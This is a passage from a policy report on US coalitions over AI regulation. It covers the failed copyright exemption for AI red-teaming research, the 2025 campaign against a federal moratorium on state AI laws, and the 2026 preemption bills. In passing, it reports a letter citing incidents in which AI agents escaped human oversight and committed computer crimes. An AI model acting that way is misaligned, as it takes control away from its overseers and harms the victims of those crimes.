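Some researchers also asked the federal government for protection. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let people get around access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

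Other supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs for other businesses, wanted the exemption to cover more kinds of harmful output, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The council first called the work "alignment" research, then switched to "trustworthiness" at the suggestion of academics who considered that term broader and more common. A petition about bias had therefore grown to cover other concerns. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the public comments in favor came from Weiss, academics, and security and technology-policy groups. None came from the main harms-focused or safety-focused organizations.

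The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the exemption could apply to any disc player that contained AI. Other opponents argued that the researchers hadn't identified a technical lock they needed to bypass, and that terms of service were the real obstacle. But the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of the research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported.

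In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, rejected the petition for an exemption from section 1201. The office agreed that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright. But it found that companies' contracts and control of their platforms were restricting researchers, and that an exemption would change neither. Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the office, stressed that the decision was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

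Some supporters saw a benefit in the Copyright Office's reasoning even though they lost. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the implication that common ways of testing AI don't violate section 1201. That should make a copyright lawsuit against a researcher harder to win, but it doesn't protect researchers from account suspensions or breach-of-contract claims. The office suggested that Congress might want to act.

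### Protection by late 2026

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, a Federation of American Scientists memo concluded that few had kept the promise. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had channels for reporting flaws, but these don't stop a company from suing the people who use them or suspending their accounts. The channels are also narrow. For example, Longpre and colleagues reported that Google's reward program covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines. They still considered safe harbors essential.

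In January, HackerOne (2026) published a voluntary standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that it includes people who study safety and other unexpected behavior. It could therefore protect bias researchers whom a security policy leaves out, if the developer adopts it.

California's SB 53 gives outside researchers little help. They can report safety incidents to the state, but the law's whistleblower clause doesn't protect them if a company suspends their accounts for doing so.

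### Misuse, cost and publication

A safe harbor might protect people who want to misuse a model. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. That works for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for account suspensions, because a person whose account stayed open could obtain dangerous information before anyone reviewed the case. Registering plans in advance would reduce this risk, but the paper's version favors people at recognized research institutions, so the artist whom Midjourney suspended might not qualify.

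Companies would also have to pay people to sort through reports, many of them useless. Universities could take over some of the work of approving researchers, and a standard form should make each report quicker to assess. But easier reporting would probably lead to more reports, so the total cost could still rise. The tool's designers have not yet measured whether it saves developers time.

Publication is the hardest problem, because a finding that helps a developer fix a flaw may also help an attacker exploit it. The usual 90 days of confidentiality gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but if many models share it, it could remain in some of them long after one company has fixed it. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. The 2026 tool avoids this by not storing reports, but the organizations that receive them may store them, and the proposed coordination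 center would have to.

Harms-focused and safety-focused organizations could easily disagree about publication even if they both support safe harbors. People who lose jobs because of a biased model need to know about the bias, and publicity pressures the company to remove it. Detailed evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen may need to stay confidential for much longer than 90 days. Longpre and his co-authors conceded in 2024 that the objections to their proposals needed more study.

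## The campaign against a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

By the spring of 2025, most of the laws that harms-focused and safety-focused organizations had won or still hoped to win in the United States were state laws. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Groups that had never agreed on which AI laws to pass opposed the ban because they wanted states to remain free to pass their own. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

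### What section 43201(c) barred

The ban was one subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The rest of section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize computer systems with AI. The text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last category covered any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score or recommendation to influence or replace a person's decision. A landlord's statistical formula for screening tenants could have counted even if it contained no AI.

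A state could still have enforced a law that met three conditions:

1. Its main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up procedures such as permits and procurement.
2. It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law imposed it equally on other systems doing a comparable job.
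3. Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on costs, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

A separate exception spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

Supporters, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium the year before, read the three conditions as alternatives. Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that general laws on fraud, privacy or discrimination would survive as long as they treated AI like other technology. But the text joined the conditions with "and", so a general consumer law might also have had to promote AI, which few such laws do. A court could have avoided that odd result by holding that a general law doesn't regulate AI in the first place.

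Frazier and Thierer also suggested that a state could avoid the ban by strengthening its rules for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use, instead of outlawing AI discrimination in lending. That advice looks risky because the ban also covered automated decision systems.

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), estimated how likely the ban was to void particular state laws. The table combines examples from that report and *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

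| Subject | Example | Chance of being voided |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Colorado's AI Act; Illinois's law on AI in employment | Likely |
| Disclosure | Utah's rule that companies reveal their use of generative AI | Likely |
| Children | New York's limits on addictive social media feeds | Possible |
| Performers | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, against AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness | Possible |
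| Facial recognition | Maine's limits on its use by officials | Possible |
| Government's own use of AI | New Hampshire's rules for state agencies | Unlikely |

Haykel added that the ban would also curb frontier AI laws, such as the vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE bill. A state could have passed such a law during the ten-year ban but could not have enforced it.

The moratorium's drafters did not distinguish between reasons for regulating AI, which did much to unite their opponents. As written, the ban threatened the interests of a fair-housing group, a parent suing a chatbot company, a country singer and the Center for AI Safety. A ban limited to laws on frontier AI would not have harmed the fair-housing group.

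Haykel objected that Congress would remove the state laws and put nothing in their place. But Haykel accepted in the report that federal preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies the cost of following many different state laws.

### The letters

Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power, organized the first big letter, dated 19 May. The letter dealt mostly with present harms, including biased medical decisions, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage minors to hurt themselves. But the signers also wrote that Congress's inaction left millions open to discrimination and exposed everyone to "unpredictable safety risks". Later, Demand Progress and its allies listed the abuses that might follow, from rent decisions and civil-rights violations to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons.

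DAIR and Encode both signed that letter. It avoided the quarrel of 2023 by mentioning weapons but not superintelligence or extinction, and by not ranking the dangers.

Two days later Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance sent a letter about children, signed by 77 groups. According to Common Sense Media (2025), the groups warned that states would lose the power to regulate sexualized AI companions and social media algorithms and to protect whistleblowers. Adam Billen, Encode's head of public policy, argued that big technology companies could already stall bills in Congress and now wanted to stop the states from acting as well. Neither Billen's statement nor the published extracts from the letter mention catastrophic risk.

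The third letter came on 12 June from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 national organizations. It focused on discrimination and did not mention catastrophic risks. The signers wrote that the moratorium could stop Colorado, Virginia and Washington from requiring tests of facial recognition software, and that false matches had already led to wrongful arrests of Black people. They also feared that the moratorium could undermine older civil-rights laws that do not mention AI.

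The next table shows the number of signers. Arts groups count as harms-focused, and Encode and ARI, which work on both kinds of risk, are in a separate column. The second row uses the enlarged version that the four child-safety partners issued in late June, and the last row covers a letter against a Senate compromise.

| Letter | Signers | Safety-focused | Both | Harms-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
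| Demand Progress, 19 May | 142 | 0 | 2 | About 120 |
| Common Sense Media and partners, June version | 141 | 0 | 1 | About 130 |
| Leadership Conference, 12 June | 60 | 0 | 0 | About 55 |
| Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and others, 30 June | Over 130 | 1 | 2 | About 120 |

Some groups are hard to classify, including the Center for Humane Technology, which signed both late June letters. The remaining signers are mostly environmental, educational and business groups. However these groups are classified, the Future of Life Institute is the only clearly safety-focused signer of any of the four letters, and the Center for AI Safety signed none of them. Harms-focused organizations ran the campaign, with two partly safety-focused groups doing much of the organizing.

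The harms-focused groups overlapped far more with each other. Twenty-seven of the 60 signers of the Leadership Conference's June letter had also signed Demand Progress's May letter, including Public Citizen, the Service Employees International Union and the Leadership Conference itself. They signed both even though the May letter called AI a "nascent industry" and the June letter said it was no longer nascent. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union signed only the June letter.

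### The link to broadband money

Republicans had put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions of such a bill that have little to do with the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on which ones those are.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban on 5 June as a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose federal broadband subsidies from the BEAD program. Haykel noticed that Cruz's version also dropped the House text's exception for criminal penalties, which made it broader in that respect.

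The parliamentarian accepted the condition at first, then required clearer wording that it applied only to $500 million in new money. Encode AI (2025) replied that the wording still put a state's share of the existing $42.5 billion at risk if the state took any of the new money. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), groups spread this warning quickly and the broadband link "backfired" on Cruz.

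The threat to popular internet grants gave senators a reason to object that had nothing to do with AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked this threat. On 25 June, Demand Progress updated its letter for the Senate, with almost the same signers. Demand Progress and its allies called the funding condition "budgetary blackmail" and wrote, "There is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable." The Leadership Conference had also told senators that edits could not save the moratorium. These refusals mattered because Cruz was about to offer some of the opponents a deal.

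### The deal between Blackburn and Cruz

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the Senate's most vocal conservative opponent of the moratorium. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act for its music industry, and she had spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on social media. On 28 June she publicly shared the child-safety groups' letter. The next day she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her bill.

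The exemptions protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and on Monday advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders. In a letter the same day, more than 130 organizations explained that states had written many of these laws specifically to address AI, so the laws burdened AI by design and could fail the test. The ELVIS Act was an obvious example.

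The Leadership Conference opposed the deal for a different reason, arguing in *The Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “NO” on Cruz-Blackburn Amendment 2602* that the amendment would still block civil-rights laws. It also announced that it would count the vote in its ratings of senators.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening. She said in a statement that the provision could still let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole moratorium, and the Senate voted on it after four in the morning. Even Cruz supported it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's broader bill, voted no.

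Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. In *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a claim by Neil Chilson, a supporter of light regulation, that once the moratorium was going to fail, Republican leaders tried to save face by showing unity rather than leaving a record of who had backed it. Cruz insisted, perhaps correctly, that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

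### Who changed the outcome

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats and Democrats uniformly opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to strike it. The Leadership Conference and Demand Progress could help keep Democrats united, but they had little influence over the Republican senators whose votes would decide the outcome. Those senators had more reason to listen to Republicans in their home states.

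Many Republicans in state office opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, as well as legislators from every state. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the governors. The attorneys general enforce state consumer laws and stood to lose some of that power. Legislators had their own bills to protect. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that she first thought of a new law protecting children, which the moratorium would undo (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

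Conservative activists pressed the same senators. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty". Davis said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Thierer, who had supported the moratorium, thought it failed because of Republican hostility toward big technology companies.

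The best evidence that the nonprofits influenced the outcome comes from the last two days. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the 130-group letter appears to have sparked Blackburn's reversal. The timing fits, and her statement echoed the letter's concerns about children and artists. But Bannon and Davis reportedly began calling her office on the same Monday, and Mowshowitz relays a claim that Bannon's show played a key role. Blackburn had several reasons to leave the deal within a few hours, and her public statement doesn't show how much each one mattered.

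The officials and the nonprofits were also not independent of each other. Nonprofits helped organize a letter of protest from 260 state legislators, who were divided almost evenly between the parties. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* (2025) lists Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition among the organizers. The legislators meant what they signed, but without the organizers Congress might have heard from them separately or too late.

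The music industry probably mattered more than its place on the letters suggests, because Blackburn represents Tennessee. Cruz offered exemptions for performers and children but none for job applicants or people worried about frontier models, which shows whose objections he thought he had to meet. The exemptions could also have split the coalition. If they had been sound, Blackburn might have stayed in the deal, and Colorado's discrimination law and any future frontier law would then have been unenforceable for five years.

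Public opinion favored the moratorium's opponents, though some of the evidence comes from the campaign itself. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* reports a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that AI brings risks and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but few people would disagree with a statement worded that way.

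Republican officials and activists probably applied most of the pressure that changed votes. The nonprofits helped organize some of that pressure, showed what the broadband clause might do, and explained the flaw in the compromise before the Senate could pass it. Fear of catastrophe played little public role. Mowshowitz, who worries about it a great deal, complained that people hardly mentioned it during the fight, although he presumed it had influenced some of them.

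### The defense bill and the executive order

On 17 November, less than five months after the victory, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

The opponents responded much faster this time. On 19 November, Demand Progress again organized a letter, signed by more than 250 organizations, over a hundred more than in May. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla and Friends of the Earth among the signers and quotes the letter's warning about rents, civil rights, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which repeats the May text word for word. House members led by Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, sent their own letter of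 protest on 26 November, citing the 99–1 vote (Matsui 2025).

Republicans also remained divided. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and governors Ron DeSantis and Sanders among the opponents, alongside Gavin Newsom. In early December Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that ARI credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. But ARI was one of the campaigners and had reason to celebrate. As in July, the Republican opponents may have been enough by themselves to make leaders give up.

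Trump had held back a draft executive order while Republicans looked for a bill that could carry the ban. On 11 December he acted without Congress and signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, again used broadband money as leverage, and called for a federal law to override many state rules. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so they stayed in force unless a court struck them down. But a state that expects a lawsuit or a loss of funds may hesitate to pass new AI laws.

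The coalition had twice persuaded Congress to leave a provision out of a large bill, but it could not stop an executive order that way. Undoing the order takes a court ruling, a new president or a new law, and a law needs active supporters. In March 2026 House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026) lists 35 cosponsors, all of them Democrats. Republicans who had been willing to drop a clause from a budget bill were apparently less willing to cosponsor a repeal of their own president's order.

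### Why opposition is easier to share than a program

The moratorium's opponents formed a blocking coalition, whose members work together to stop a measure but need not agree on what should replace it. Encode's Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it is "easier to rally people who have very different terminal goals against a common enemy" than to get them to support the same thing.

Part of the reason is that a bill's opponents can have different or even conflicting objections, while its supporters all have to accept the same text. Every new member therefore strengthens a blocking coalition without requiring much compromise from the others, but a new member of a coalition for a bill may ask for a clause that drives someone else away. Demand Progress's signers told Congress that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill but were united against the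 moratorium.

The moratorium's opponents had different reasons and did not have to agree on which was best. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists the Teamsters' concern for workers, Data & Society's concern about discrimination in government programs, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies' concern about child pornography. It also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze without a federal plan.

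A comparison with SB 53 supports Revanur more directly, because Encode helped lead both campaigns in 2025. DAIR signed the May and June letters against the moratorium, and EFF and the Leadership Conference signed the June letter. All three were therefore willing to defend California's right to pass a frontier law, but none was among the supporters of SB 53 in September, when it was about to pass. The comparison is imperfect because national organizations often stay out of bills in a single state.

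Congress's rules also favor a measure's opponents. The moratorium's backers had to get it through the House, the Byrd rule and the Senate, while its opponents needed to win at only one stage. Its defeat may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to block a controversial clause in a closely divided Senate, not just how easily organizations agree on what to oppose.

The moratorium's supporters also had a common enemy, the growing number of state AI laws, and by Mowshowitz's account they had the backing of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They still couldn't hold together, which is evidence against Revanur's point because it shows that a shared enemy doesn't guarantee a lasting alliance. Revanur says that companies, trade associations and the White House disagreed about how much to concede and what to propose besides preemption. That disagreement partly supports her argument, because it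 began when they had to write a text.

Lawmakers can also win over some opponents with concessions. The compromise offered child-safety groups and musicians most of what they had asked for, while leaving everyone else worse off, and the groups rejected it. They may have refused out of solidarity, since their letter of 30 June also defended AI safeguards in general, or mainly because the exemptions would have had little effect. An effective exemption for children would have tested their solidarity much more, but Cruz never offered one.

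Revanur adds that repeated fights build trust. When someone objects to a line in a bill, she says, allies who have worked together can settle it in a phone call. By the time of her interview, Encode was in its third fight over preemption, and its allies were holding regular coordination calls. According to Demand Progress, more than 130 groups signed another letter in 2026, opposing a preemption bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The groups have stayed together longer than a one-time coalition of convenience would, but they have faced the threat of preemption throughout, so it is not yet clear whether they would keep working together without it.

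The July victory protected state laws that child-safety groups already had, but it may have set back the federal law they wanted, the Kids Online Safety Act. IAPP judged that Blackburn's reversal had angered the leaders of both commerce committees and made her bill much less likely to advance. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) similarly expected the dispute to make talks on the bill harder to resume.

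Safety-focused groups could oppose the moratorium by talking about deepfakes and children. Mowshowitz saw nothing dishonest in that, because opponents of a bad bill can fairly point out all its faults, but he thought supporters of a good bill have to explain what they really want it to do. The problem for safety-focused groups was that a senator who voted to protect the ELVIS Act had heard very little about why a state might need to regulate frontier models.

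## From opposing preemption to agreeing on federal rules

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal AI rules in return for overriding state laws. The 2025 moratorium had offered nothing in return, so everyone with a state law to protect could oppose it. Groups have more trouble staying united against an offer of federal rules, because the rules one group wants may do nothing for another group that would lose its state laws.

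The table shows the problem for a safety-focused group and a civil-rights group. The numbers are invented and represent how much better or worse off each group would be than if Congress did nothing.

| Bill | Safety group | Civil-rights group |
|---|---|---|
| A: strict federal rules on frontier models, and no state AI laws | +2 | −3 |
| B: strict federal rules on discrimination, and no state AI laws | −3 | +2 |
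| C: moderate federal rules on frontier models, with states free to go further | +1 | 0 |

Both groups could accept Bill C, but the safety group would gain more from Bill A and might leave the alliance to get it. Its choice depends on which bill is more likely to pass and on whether it expects to need the civil-rights group again. The civil-rights group has no reason to oppose Bill C but little reason to spend staff time on it. The bill's supporters could add something on discrimination, though each addition might lose them votes in Congress.

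### The Great American AI Act

The White House published its own proposal on 20 March. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but to let them keep enforcing general child-protection laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more substantial offer on 4 June, when they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join.

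The draft offered safety-focused groups a lot, including SB 53's duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, federal licensing of auditors, and $100 million a year for the government's main AI testing office. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the frameworks. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

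In exchange, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for a period of three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named a California law on disclosing training data as one it would override. Her office also said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

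Bullock argued that courts would probably apply the clause more widely. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not let the state do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company can obey only by retraining its model regulates development, even if written as a rule about deployment. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly void a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates children in sexual conversations, and might void several states' laws on chatbots and children.

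Representative Ted Lieu, a leader of a House Democratic commission on AI, described "intense" pushback from civil-rights, labor and safety groups, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. The commission refused to support the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO labor federation and ARI opposed the draft's preemption clause.

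Demand Progress organized a letter against the draft, signed by more than 130 groups, including the Service Employees International Union, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. The signers told congressional leaders that states had deliberately kept their AI laws consistent, so the conflicting patchwork that companies feared had "not materialized". That was largely true of the frontier laws, since New York had rewritten its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. But Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* exaggerated when it called the draft a federal ban on states regulating AI. Its example was AI that makes decisions about people's health and jobs, which states could mostly have kept regulating as a use of AI.

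Safety-focused groups refused the offer too, although it was aimed largely at them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it.

Safety groups had their own reasons for refusing, though their refusal may look like solidarity with the civil-rights groups. Bullock expected states to pass stronger frontier laws between 2027 and 2029, and the draft would have blocked them. That made the draft worse for the safety side than Bill A in the table. Bullock predicted that most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child-safety advocates, would stop opposing the draft if Congress overrode only the state laws that the federal rules directly replaced.

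### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which tested something close to that prediction. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for companies that deploy AI.

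The federal rules also became stricter. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

Under the narrower clause, safety groups would mainly be trading their own state laws, such as SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, for stronger federal ones. Civil-rights groups would no longer lose laws on hiring or housing so that other groups could get rules on weapons.

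Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but offered to work with the sponsors, and it backed the new bill once they had narrowed the preemption, according to *ICYMI*, published by Lori Trahan's office. Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. In *What They’re Saying*, Trahan's office quotes praise from people at nine organizations, four of which, including Encode, also wanted changes. None of the nine is a civil-rights organization or a union.

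ARI did not endorse the FRONTIER Act. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to build. The override also had no end date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. Carson feared that the bill's loose wording might also override laws protecting patients and consumers, and disliked letting developers judge whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

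A consumer group accepted the trade while a group that works on catastrophic risk held out for better terms, so a group's main concern predicts its position less reliably than the table suggests.

### The September letter to the Senate

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals told Senate leaders what they would accept, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They cited whistleblowers and the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. The most advanced systems, they wrote, present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They set three minimum conditions for a federal law:

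1. The government, rather than the companies, sets binding safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators examine models before companies release them or use them internally, and audits are mandatory.
3. Federal law is a floor, so states can add stricter rules.

The first condition goes beyond SB 53, which makes companies follow safety frameworks they write themselves. It also goes beyond the July bill, which would have set minimum requirements for those frameworks but let developers decide whether to release a model. The third condition rules out even the narrow preemption that Public Knowledge had accepted, but Public Knowledge signed the letter anyway, as did Encode.

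At least five clearly safety-focused organizations signed this letter, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, while none of the four main letters against the 2025 moratorium had more than one. ARI and Encode, which work on both kinds of risk, also signed. Twelve of the other signers work mainly on consumer protection, children, democracy or similar causes, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

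Demand Progress had kept extinction out of its 2025 letters, but its lobbying arm signed a text that came close to naming it. This shows that such language no longer kept consumer groups from signing, though it doesn't prove that they had adopted the safety side's view of AI, since people do sign letters they only half agree with. The incidents of that summer are the most likely reason for the change, since the signers listed them first.

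The letter contains nothing about discrimination, surveillance or jobs. Its signers mention chatbot protections for children only among other measures that deserve attention. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the AFL-CIO did not sign. Nobody has shown that they objected to the letter, and some may not have been asked to sign.

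In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced the act in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Civil-rights advocates also warned that new federal policies could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI, as Brown reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (2026).

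These groups faced threats from federal agencies and from a state legislature, and a federal floor for frontier models would have stopped neither. Like Bill C in the table, the September letter would have taken nothing from civil-rights groups but given them very little, which may be why they put their effort elsewhere.

### Attorneys general and Guardrails Action

Eight days later, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa similarly asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for international cooperation to pace AI development, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) reports. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's office, adds the conditions that Congress not preempt state AI regulation and that attorneys general have full authority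 to enforce the federal rules. The July bill already let attorneys general who opted in enforce much of it, so preemption was the larger obstacle.

Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium in 2025, but only 26 signed this appeal. The drop fits Sneha Revanur's view that it is easier to agree on opposing something than on a program, although some of the other 14 may have had different reasons for not signing.

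In October, progressive groups took their demands to candidates. Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, as Gold reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026). A threat like this a month before an election is harder for a candidate to ignore than a policy letter, if the groups have the members to carry it out.

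### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She described further changes on 1 December in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The table compares each version with what the September signers asked for.

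| September demand | June draft | July bill | Trahan's later plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Minimum quality for companies' frameworks | The same, plus emergency suspension of models | Orders to fix particular problems or pause a model if its developer controls catastrophic risk poorly |
| Independent audits | Licensed auditors, but unclear consequences for a bad result | Annual audits, and continuous assessment of the largest developers | Evaluators with access inside the largest labs |
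| A floor that states can exceed | No, a three-year override | No, a permanent override on three subjects | Yes |

The revisions moved toward the letter's positions on every point, and Trahan credits months of feedback from a broad coalition. But the election explains the floor at least as well. By mid-November she knew that Republicans would not control the next House, so she had less need for a preemption clause they would accept.

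A floor may also reduce support for the bill. Obernolte had presented the July version as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and a floor allows that patchwork. Preemption was the main thing technology companies stood to gain from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Without relief from state laws, companies have less reason to accept audits and emergency orders. President Trump, who asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, can also still veto the bill.

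By early December Congress had not overridden any state AI law, and Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill. That text will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state might require reports of more kinds of incidents than the federal law but give companies longer to file them. A company could argue that the state law is weaker and therefore void, while the state's attorney general argues the opposite.

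## Encode and other groups that connect the two sides

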